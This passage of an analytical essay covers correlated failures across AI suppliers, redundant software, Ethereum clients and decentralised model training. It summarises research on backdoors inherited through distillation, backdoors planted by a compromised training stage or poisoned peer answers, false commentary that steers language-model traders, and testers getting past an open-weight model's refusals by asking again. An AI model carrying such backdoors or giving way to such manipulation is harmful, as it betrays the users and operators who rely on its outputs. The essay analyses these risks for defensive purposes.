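Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against this explanation. In a separate pool of ten small language models, systemic adversarial robustness fell by 15.0% during distillation, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. This suggests that individual weakening doesn't fully explain the systemic decline, but it isn't proof, because the number of attacks can fall proportionally faster than individual robustness even when models fail independently.

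An appendix describes the original models in the pool of six as base models, which had not yet had safety training. Such a model may fail to give a harmful answer because it is bad at following instructions, rather than because it has learned to refuse. Some of the later increase in harmful answers may therefore have occurred simply because the models became better at doing what people asked.

A better experiment would divide copies of the same models into three groups and give each group the same amount of training. Models in the first group would all learn from one teacher, those in the second would each have a different teacher, and those in the third would learn from text written by people. If the number of attacks fell by the same amount in all three groups, further training would be the cause. If it fell most in the first group, the shared teacher would be the cause.

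Other researchers already use parts of this design. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of hidden behaviours in models, compares distilled students with students that had no teacher. However, the things being compared need to be otherwise similar. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares distilled reasoning data with a collection of worked mathematics problems, but the two also differ in subject and format, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

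### What students inherit

There is better evidence that a student model can inherit a particular weakness from its teacher. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained copies of two Qwen models on correct solutions from three teachers. One teacher was unusually bad at recovering after someone led its reasoning astray. Its students were worse at this than the other teachers' students, even though both groups scored about the same on an ordinary mathematics test.

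The students started out the same and all had further training, so the difference probably came from the teachers. The training data contained only correct solutions, so a developer who checked it for mistakes would not have found the problem. However, this was a weakness in reasoning, and the experiment did not test whether attacks that work on the teacher would also work on its students.

Other flaws are harder to pass on. *Selective Transfer* tested backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a model receives a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the model refuse to answer. Few of these backdoors reached students that had learned only from the teacher's text, but they transferred much more strongly when the students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word.

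A closed model's developer can use the full probabilities to train its own smaller models, but outsiders usually see only the text. A backdoor of this kind would therefore be more likely to spread among one company's models than to a competitor's model trained on their answers.

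## Does using several suppliers make failures independent?

A company that depends on one AI service can pay for a second and switch to it when the first fails. How much this helps depends on how often both fail at the same time, which is much harder to find out than how often each one fails.

### The arithmetic of a second supplier

Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. If instead both run on the same cloud, and that cloud's outages cause half of each service's downtime, both are down at once about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. That is about fifty times as long as with independent outages, and it means that adding a second supplier only halves a customer's downtime.

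| Share of each service's downtime that has a common cause | Time when both of two services are down | Time when all of three services are down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

If a common cause accounts for just 1% of each service's downtime, both services are down at once for twice as long as they would be if their failures were independent. Once that share reaches 10%, adding a third supplier hardly helps, because the common cause takes it down too. A customer in the 50% row would gain far more from replacing one supplier with another that uses a different cloud than from adding a third.

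The common cause can also be a software library such as LiteLLM, or the gateway a customer uses to switch between suppliers. If the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, the customer loses service about 0.11% of the time, even if the two suppliers behind it fail independently.

One supplier's outage can also overload another, so a backup that works in a test may fail when many customers switch to it at once. If spending in the Menlo Ventures survey roughly matches traffic, and Anthropic's 40% share moved to OpenAI and Google during an outage, those two would have to handle about 83% more traffic than usual.

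A second supplier that holds the same data also adds another place to steal it from, as with the copied secret model.

Outages are easy to notice, but when a service keeps running and gives a wrong answer, the customer may find out only by comparing it with another supplier's answer. That comparison won't reveal the error if both suppliers make the same mistake.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have relied on comparing separately written programs for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000,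 two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with one another. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

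Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But joint failures were much more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. This may be because the students found much the same parts of the problem most difficult, as they reported in a questionnaire.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

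### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to five AI coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

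Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program may wrongly reject points that fit. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages.

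Using a different agent made only a modest difference. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs by different agents, and in 87 of those pairs (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 34 of the 52 pairs (65%) by the same agent.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three among the 48 programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

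But much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of about 18,600 failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The gain was also far smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. In that case, the expected number of joint failures was 115 across the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

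Shared failures among 18 of the programs could explain the gap. In the published figures, these programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, a random group of three would include at least two of them 31% of the time, and the wrong answer would win the vote. Groups would then fail an average of about 131 times (31% of 419), which matches the average that Ron and colleagues found.

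On this task, a customer would have done best with a single supplier. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any three of them would have matched or beaten every mixed group. But the test covered one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. Another agent might do best on a different task, so a customer who doesn't know which supplier is best may still want several.

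Tests cannot easily show that two very reliable programs fail independently. If each fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. A million tests would probably reveal no joint failures, even if the true rate were ten times as high. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

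### Hard cases and missing data

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older theory of joint failure to analyse what happens when one AI writes software and another checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

(average chance of a flaw × average chance of missing it) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together from task to task. It is positive when the writer and checker do worse on the same tasks, as the two unrelated models did in the earlier example with easy and hard questions. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the writer leaves a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones. If the checker misses flaws at the same rates, 1.64% of tasks end with an undetected flaw, instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

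If the checker instead missed 18% of flaws in easy tasks and 2% in hard ones, the figure would be only 0.36%. A second supplier that is strong where the first is weak is therefore better than one that is merely independent. The checker may not need to be another language model. Ghanem points out that conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover.

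One proposed measure of independence compares how often a checker misses flaws the writer introduced with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 16% of the writer's flaws but only 10% of the others, the ratio is 1.6, and the writer and checker are failing together. Changing vendors may not bring the ratio down to 1, because different vendors' models may have learned from the same public code.

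In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine mathematically whether models trained on a single dataset can avoid all failing on the same case. They distinguish failures caused by random choices during training, which another training run on the same data may avoid, from failures caused by gaps in the data, which training more models won't fill.

Suppose a rare kind of case makes up one in 1,000 examples. A dataset of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing no such cases. If it has none, every model trained on it may fail on them. Cutting the chance of having none to 1% takes about 4,600 examples, no matter how many models learn from them.

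Cohen and colleagues discuss ordinary errors, not attacks. But an attack method that nobody has recorded is presumably missing from every developer's training data too.

### The simulated traders

Different suppliers' models may also react alike to the same news. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that traded in an imaginary market. Ross and colleagues first showed seven models 64 situations with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. A sensible trader buys when the price is below an asset's true value and sells when it is above. They therefore removed the part of each model's behaviour that was explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the rest matched between models.

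The match was closer between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. They also estimate that averaging the decisions of any number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's unexplained variance.

This is weak evidence for a claim about suppliers. Ross and colleagues list eight models for their experiments, two from each of four developers, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a real effect. The 21 pairs that seven models form are also not separate pieces of evidence, since each model appears in six of them. Most of the models were small and cheap, so the trend may not continue among the strongest models.

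The second part of the study put language models into a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Other traders bought and sold at random. As the models replaced these traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. Acting alike helped as long as the models had accurate information.

Ross and colleagues then gave every model the same false commentary in each round, with eight comments stating that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and instructing the models to trade on a lower one. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but under the false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders,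 54% of Claude Haiku's and 42% of Claude Sonnet's did so.

An attacker who can plant false information in a source that many traders use may therefore not need to break into any of their suppliers. But the simulation probably makes this look easier than it is. The random traders ignored all information, and the market had no people or conventional trading programs that could notice the wrong price and profit from correcting it.

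The simulation also did not test whether using several suppliers would help, because each market contained only one company's model at a time. It shows that the mechanism can work under these conditions, but not how likely it is in a real market or how much a mixture of models would weaken it.

### One system made from many

If separate suppliers share so many weaknesses, a single system that combines them might do just as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this argument about decisions such as hiring. They simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. The employers either all used the same estimate, each used their own, or all used the average of everyone's estimates. The average led to the best hires, with separate estimates close behind and the single shared estimate further back.

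The average does well because every decision draws on all the information. If nine estimates each have a typical error of 0.5 points, and the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a typical error of about 0.17 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 0.37 points. Hedden and Raghavan accept that real algorithms probably make correlated errors. They also doubt that combining algorithms is always practical, because someone would have to collect all the data and repeat much of each employer's work.

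They reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without one whichever system employers use. This argument doesn't apply to security, because the number of break-ins isn't fixed, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one company doesn't make the next company any safer.

Hedden and Raghavan consider people who try to game the system. A candidate who learns to beat one test gains little if that test is a small part of an average. However, they do not consider an attacker who can falsify the output of one of the algorithms. The damage from a falsified output depends on how the system combines the scores. The table shows what it would take to raise a candidate who scores 0 on nine algorithms to a combined score of 1.

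| Combined score | What the attacker must falsify |
|---|---|
| The highest of the nine | One score, by 1 point |
| The average, with no limit on scores | One score, by 9 points |
| The average, with scores limited to between −3 and 3 | At least three scores |
| The median, or middle score | Five scores |

The differences matter because Hedden and Raghavan's examples include a system that takes the highest score. In one theoretical model of hiring, this system picks the best candidates almost perfectly when there are enough algorithms, but an attacker has to corrupt only one of them. Taking the median is much safer, for the same reason that quorum designs in decentralised systems are. But it gives no protection if a single trick works on five of the nine algorithms, and one attack template in the competition for AI agents worked on nine different models.

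The choice of formula also does not protect the program that applies it. If an attacker has a 5% chance each year of taking over each of nine employers' separate algorithms, or the same chance of taking over one program that combines them, an average of 0.45 employers are affected per year in both cases. But a takeover of the shared program affects all nine employers at once, as with customer records held by a single company.

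The combined system is therefore still more accurate, but it can do much worse if someone attacks it. The employers could reduce the danger by pooling their security budgets as well as their algorithms. If that cut the chance of a takeover to 1%, the average number affected would fall to 0.09. They might also maintain their own algorithms, so that they could return to them if someone took over the shared system.

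### What insurers and financial regulators advise

Shared failures matter to insurers because one fault can produce many claims at once. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, a correlation of 0.1 between claims raises the standard deviation of its total payout from about $3 million to about $32 million. The insurer then needs much more money in reserve, though its average loss is still $10 million.

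In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, based on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the researchers distinguish two risks. Concentration risk comes from depending on a common supplier, such as a cloud company. Correlation risk comes from different systems making similar mistakes, which can happen even when every supplier is working normally.

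The report advises companies to map the models, data sources and infrastructure behind each business process, instead of just counting suppliers. Companies should also know which decisions their AI systems can carry out without approval, and test whether essential work can continue when those systems misbehave. The advice is sensible and fits the arithmetic of common causes. But the interviews can't show how often shared failures happen or what they cost, and most of the interviewees worked for the insurer that published the report. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) says such risks are becoming harder for insurers to price.

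The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before a firm signs a contract for an important function, it must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. The firm also needs a plan for leaving the supplier, but the Act does not require it to have a second one.

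European supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector. They can inspect those suppliers, make recommendations and penalise any that don't cooperate with an inspection. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was developing AI models. In Britain, the Treasury can similarly designate a supplier as critical, and regulators can then set rules for it directly.

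Banks' preparations seem to lag behind their confidence. The consultancy KPMG (2026), which sells advice on such risks, reported in July that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. About half had run only one test of such a disruption, and more than a quarter had run none.

Registers can show that suppliers rely on the same cloud, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the suppliers' models make the same mistakes. A bank might use models from two developers on two clouds, and both could still approve the same fraudulent loan. To estimate that risk, the bank could run both models on the same past applications, including known frauds, and count how often both are wrong. The European rules do not specifically require this comparison.

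## How can a decentralised system stay secure when some parts are compromised?

Few companies can prove that their suppliers fail independently. Engineers can assume that some parts will fail or be compromised by an attacker, and design the rest to keep working without them.

### Networks without a centre

In the early 1960s, Paul Baran of RAND studied how the US military could keep its stations in contact after a nuclear attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compares three kinds of network. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, and losing the hub cuts off everyone. A decentralised network links several hubs, each with its own stations, so an enemy has to destroy a few hubs rather than one. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbours and there is no hub. These names describe the layout of the links rather than who controls them,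 so one company could own every station in a distributed network.

Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, which would take at least 323 links to connect. He found that about three times that many links was enough to withstand very heavy damage. Nearly all the surviving stations could still reach one another if messages could take any open route. Adding more links helped little. But past a certain level of destruction, the network quickly split into disconnected groups.

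Spreading the network out also meant that an attacker would need far more weapons to break it. Baran calculated that cutting a network in two across 32 links would take 288 weapons, if each had a 50% chance of destroying its target and the enemy wanted a better than 90% chance of success. Four of the same weapons would be enough to destroy a single hub with the same chance of success.

Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, wrote that each extra part can multiply a system's reliability only if the parts fail independently. Distance between stations helped make their failures independent, because one bomb was unlikely to destroy two of them. Distance does not protect against a flaw in software that every station runs.

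Many real networks also have hubs that nobody planned. Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated networks of 10,000 points, a few of which had far more links than the rest, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). Removing 5% of the points at random did not lengthen the average route between those that remained. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it, and removing about 18% in this way broke the network into fragments.

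"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" (2000) tested a map of the 6,209 networks that made up the internet at the time. Random failures did little harm, but removing the best-connected 3% or so, fewer than 200 networks, split the map into disconnected pieces. The test counted links but ignored how much traffic each could carry, and disabling 200 large networks at once would be hard. Still, a system can survive years of random faults and be fragile against an attacker who chooses the targets.

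### Agreement despite traitors

Baran's stations either worked or didn't, but a compromised member of a group can do more harm than one that has stopped working, because it can send conflicting messages to different members. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many compromised members a group can tolerate.

Suppose a commander and two lieutenants have to agree whether to attack. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. If both lieutenants obey the order they receive, a treacherous commander can send one forward and the other back. A group of three therefore cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one of them is a traitor.

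A group of four can tolerate one traitor if the lieutenants tell one another what orders they received and follow the majority. In general, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 members. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each simulate up to f members and solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

Unforgeable signatures make the task easier because a lieutenant can no longer invent an order. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already shown in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that 2f + 1 members are then enough to tolerate f traitors. But this assumes that members can tell when a message is missing, and on the internet a silent traitor looks the same as a loyal member with a slow connection.

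A group of n members on such a network must be able to act on n − f replies, because f traitors may never answer. But the missing replies may belong to loyal members, and f of the replies that arrived may come from traitors, leaving only n − 2f loyal replies. These outnumber the traitors' replies only if n is greater than 3f. Many decentralised systems therefore set their quorum, the number of members that must agree before the system acts, at just over two thirds.

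A group of ten can tolerate three compromised members. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each member, independently of the others, the chance of compromising more than three is about 1.3%. If all ten run the same flawed software, the attacker compromises either all of them or none, and the chance rises to 10%, the same as for a single member.

Cases in between can be worse than either extreme. In the table, each program has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that gives the attacker control of every member running it.

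| Software the ten members run | Chance that more than three are compromised |
|---|---|
| One program | 10% |
| Two programs, with five members each | 19% |
| Four programs, with three, three, two and two members | 5.2% |
| Ten programs | 1.3% |

If the members run two different programs, an attacker has two chances to find a flaw, and a flaw in either program is enough to compromise more members than the system can tolerate. Using different programs helps here only when no program runs on more than a third of the members.

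### Ethereum's clients

The Ethereum blockchain is a large-scale working example. Thousands of computers maintain its shared record of transactions with no central operator. Validators, whose owners have deposited money as security, vote on each addition. An addition becomes final when validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it.

Each validator relies on two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles the voting. Separate teams write competing versions of each to the same specification, much as in N-version programming.

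*Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains why no client should become too popular. If a client used by more than a third of validators fails, nothing becomes final until it recovers, because the remaining validators cannot reach the required two thirds. If a client used by more than two thirds has a serious bug, its validators can make an invalid version of the record final. Each could then lose up to its whole deposit of 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, by returning to the correct version.

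A smaller majority only delays the second danger. Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of validators that stop voting, so that the remaining validators can eventually hold two thirds of the total. Edgington (2026) explains in *Part 2* of his book on Ethereum that validators on the correct version of the record count as absent on a faulty client's version. If validators running the faulty client held 56% of deposits, its version would become final once the others had lost about 36% of theirs.

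Lighthouse, the most popular consensus client, has a share above a third by every recent estimate. *Client diversity* put its share at 43% in October 2025, with Prysm at 31% and Teku at 14%. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) used traffic at one relay, a service that passes proposed additions to validators. In December 2025, validators using only Lighthouse accounted for 45% of the turns the relay could observe. Another estimate from that month put Lighthouse above 56%.

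Validators are now spread more evenly across execution clients. When a bug in the Nethermind client took 8% of validators offline, 84% were running Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. *Client diversity* put Geth's share at 41% in October 2025, while stakefish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* estimates about 50%. Both figures are above a third. Nobody can order validators to switch clients, so these shares change only when many owners decide to switch.

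### The Prysm failures

On 4 December 2025, nearly every computer running Prysm, software developed by Offchain Labs, became overloaded after receiving votes from machines that seem to have fallen behind the rest of the network. Prysm rebuilt an old state of the record to check each vote, and some computers were doing this more than 700 times at once. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that voting participation fell to 75% and that 248 of 1,344 expected additions to the record never appeared.

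Ethereum kept finalising transactions because participation stayed above two thirds. Offchain Labs credit the variety of clients, and the arithmetic supports this. But the outcome also depended heavily on which client failed. The same bug in Lighthouse would have stopped finality on any of the estimates above.

In an earlier, less encouraging incident in May 2023, another burst of outdated votes overloaded both Prysm and Teku. Participation fell to 40%, and to 30.7% the next day, although Prysm had only about a third of the network. Finality stopped briefly on both days and resumed without intervention. The two programs were written separately but had the same weakness, as the students' and AI agents' programs often did. Lighthouse kept working because its developers had chosen to discard such votes. Prysm's developers fixed the problem in 2023, but a later change introduced a similar one.

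Clients can also share parts. Baxevanis (2026) reports in *The triage is the product* that in 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a flaw that let an attacker remotely crash networking software. Consensus clients from different teams rely on versions of this software. According to OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026), the flaw was in the version written in Rust, so it would not have affected every client.

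Some operators run several different clients themselves. The company RockLogic uses five execution clients and six consensus clients, according to LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production*. An operator can also require several clients to agree before its validator votes, so that a bug in one client does not cause a wrong vote.

### Splitting a key

A validator signs its votes with a secret key, and anyone who steals the key can vote in its place. The owner can split the key among several holders so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to use it.

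A straight line can be used to split a secret among several people. If the secret is 7, the owner can draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give three people one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a different arithmetic, and a curve instead of a line if three or more people must cooperate. In many of them, the secret is a signing key and each holder produces part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place.

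Splitting avoids the trade-off in the earlier example of a secret model copied to five servers, each with 1% downtime and a 1% yearly chance of a break-in. If each server instead holds one of five shares of a key, and any three shares are enough to use it, a thief must break into at least three servers, and the service fails only when at least three are down. If the servers are independent, the yearly chance of theft and the chance that the service is down at any given moment are each about one in 100,000.

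Many owners who split an Ethereum validator's key among several holders seem to give every holder the same software. Data Always looked at recent block proposals by validators with split keys. In 38% of the proposals that the relay could observe, it saw only one consensus client, though it may have missed others.

An AI developer could split authority over updates by requiring any three of five engineers to sign each release. A thief with one engineer's credentials could then not publish a malicious version the way the attackers did with LiteLLM. This would help much less if all five engineers used the same compromised tool. It would also do little to prevent an honest mistake such as CrowdStrike's, unless the signers tested the update separately.

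Splitting the key to a model's weights protects stored copies. But a machine usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder on that machine may be able to copy them without the key.

### Splitting a model

Developers can also divide the model itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so one machine can hold the first few layers and pass its results to a second machine that holds the next few, and so on. Each group of layers is called a stage.

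*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Pluralis Research trained over the internet on contributors' machines. The model had 8.6 billion parameters (weights) and was split into seven stages, and no contributor needed to hold more than one stage. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each unit of computing produced 63% as much training as it would have in a data centre.

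A patient thief could collect every stage of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose a defence in which, at intervals, one stage scrambles its output with a random transformation and the next stage reverses it. Both stages build the change into their weights and then discard the transformation. It is as if one stage began multiplying its results by five and the next began dividing by five. The model behaves as before, but stages collected at different times no longer work together.

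In tests on two small models, scrambling every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3% and used 10% more memory. A thief who tried to repair a mismatched collection needed at least 60% as much training data as someone starting from scratch. The defence assumes no attacker controls more than a small share of the machines. It doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone who can use the model can still collect its answers.

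Other projects give everyone the whole model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with participation open to anyone who had the hardware. The model scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for a similarly sized Llama 2 model that Meta released in 2023. The developers published the weights, so they did not need to keep them secret.

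Both runs were small by current standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. That gives about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs for Covenant-72B, roughly 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold. The estimate for the Pluralis model is about 1/20 of Covenant-72B's.

### New attacks on shared training

Dividing a model into stages makes it harder to steal, because a thief needs every stage, but easier to sabotage, because compromising one stage may be enough. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each of seven stages, the chance of compromising all seven is one in ten million, while the chance of compromising at least one is 52%.

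In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of one middle stage while a group gave a model further training. The attacker could not see the whole model or change the training data, but still planted a backdoor that made the model misbehave. The backdoor worked in 60% of cases even after later safety training.

In another method of sharing the work, machines write answers to practice questions and learn from one another's answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed that a malicious machine could corrupt honest ones by sharing poisoned answers, with success rates of up to 100% within 50 rounds. Their defences stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long but kept them correct.

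*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that adapt a shared model without a coordinator. One poisoned participant could make its neighbours' models refuse requests containing a secret trigger. The attack's average success rate was 48–63%, and fell to at most 2.2% when each participant checked its neighbours' changes before accepting them.

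The 3f + 1 rule helps less with a model split into stages than it does with a blockchain. A quorum works when several members answer the same question, so that the others can compare the answers. In a split model, each stage works on the previous stage's output, and one bad result spreads to every later stage. *SENTINEL* (2026) explains that older methods for tolerating compromised machines fail for this reason. Having four machines repeat every calculation and compare results would take about four times as much computing.

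*SENTINEL* checks what passes between stages. In simulations of hundreds of machines, it scored above 90% on a measure that penalises both missed attackers and false alarms. Some attackers may still get through at that score, and one might be enough to insert a backdoor.

A decentralised system can survive crashed machines more easily than compromised ones. The method in *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cut training time by up to 45% on unreliable machines by finding better routes around those that dropped out, but it isn't designed to handle machines that send false information.

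Splitting a model across computers also doesn't keep users' text private. Whoever runs the first stage receives the text, so users have to trust a stranger's computer, as customers of small hosting providers with weak security do.

### The costs of having nobody in charge

Decentralised systems are often slower to respond. During the December 2025 failure, Prysm's developers received the first reports about 45 minutes after the trouble began. They announced a workaround an hour later, and participation took more than two and a half hours after that to return to 95%. The workaround was a single setting, but each operator had to change it. With centralised control, one team could have changed it everywhere at once, though it could also have spread a mistake the same way, as CrowdStrike did.

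Releasing a security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because Ethereum's clients are open source and an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Developers often release fixes without details to give operators time to install them. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the makers of Besu, an execution client, released fixes on 27 July 2026 but did not describe the flaws until 14 August. EconoTimes' *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority* reports that in November, Lighthouse's developers issued a high-priority fix without details.

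A system with a quorum can tolerate some owners who never install the fix. If 43% of validators run Lighthouse, a little under a quarter of those must install the fix to bring the vulnerable share below a third. If 56% run it, about two fifths must.

Using several different clients creates more repair work, because each team has to find and fix the flaws in its own client. The Teku team typically received about 100 reports of possible flaws a year, but the number has risen sharply as AI has become better at finding them (EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients*). Baxevanis found that most flaws reported by AI agents are wrong, duplicates or irrelevant, and that checking the reported flaws takes more work than finding them.

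Decentralisation also makes responsibility harder to assign. Validators missed about 382 ether in rewards during the Prysm failure, although many of their owners were at fault only for choosing a popular program. If hundreds of strangers trained a model together and it did serious harm, a victim might struggle to find anyone who could have prevented it.

The Blockworks opinion piece *Web3's biggest security threat is a familiar monster* argues that much of the blockchain industry is centralised in ways users cannot see. Its examples include a privately owned link between millions of digital wallets and their blockchains, and companies whose staff can pause a chain. The piece names no companies and does not say how common such arrangements are.

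The AI training projects have central points too. Avraham and colleagues say that their run "was not decentralized". One gatekeeper program admitted every machine, and only Pluralis's own machines could average the contributors' work. Pluralis therefore needed machines in every stage, and could presumably have assembled the whole model itself. In Covenant-72B, a validator chose whose work counted in each round, and all the work passed through storage from one company, Cloudflare. Each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's expensive B200 chips, so most people could not take part even though participation was open.

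The smallest number of participants who could stop or change the system is a better test than the total number. In the Pluralis run, one was enough. But the run's central parts also provided much of its security. The gatekeeper checked the software of machines that wanted to join, and Pluralis did the averaging on its own machines, so a contributor who dropped out could not spoil a round. A version without these parts would need another defence against a saboteur who joins under many names.

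## Do open-weight models help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a model's weights gives them to both attackers and defenders. Whether this improves security depends on how much each side gains compared with what it could already get from a hosted model.

### What each side gains

Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, change it and keep it permanently. Most of the uses in the table come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

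| What the weights allow | How it helps a defender | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on private machines | Sensitive data stays with its owner | No company can watch for misuse |
| Changing the model | The defender can adapt it to a particular job | The attacker can remove its safeguards |
| Keeping a copy | No supplier can alter or withdraw it | Nobody can cut off access |
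| Examining the weights | Researchers can look for hidden faults | The attacker can look for ways to trick other people's copies |

A hospital that wants help checking its network can usually open an account with the developer of a hosted model. Open weights give it more privacy and independence, but not necessarily a new ability. A criminal whose accounts keep getting closed may have no way to use a capable model without open weights. On this reasoning, attackers gain more from open weights than defenders do, unless developers of hosted models turn defenders away too.

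The safeguards built into open-weight models hardly slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times, without having to retrain the model.

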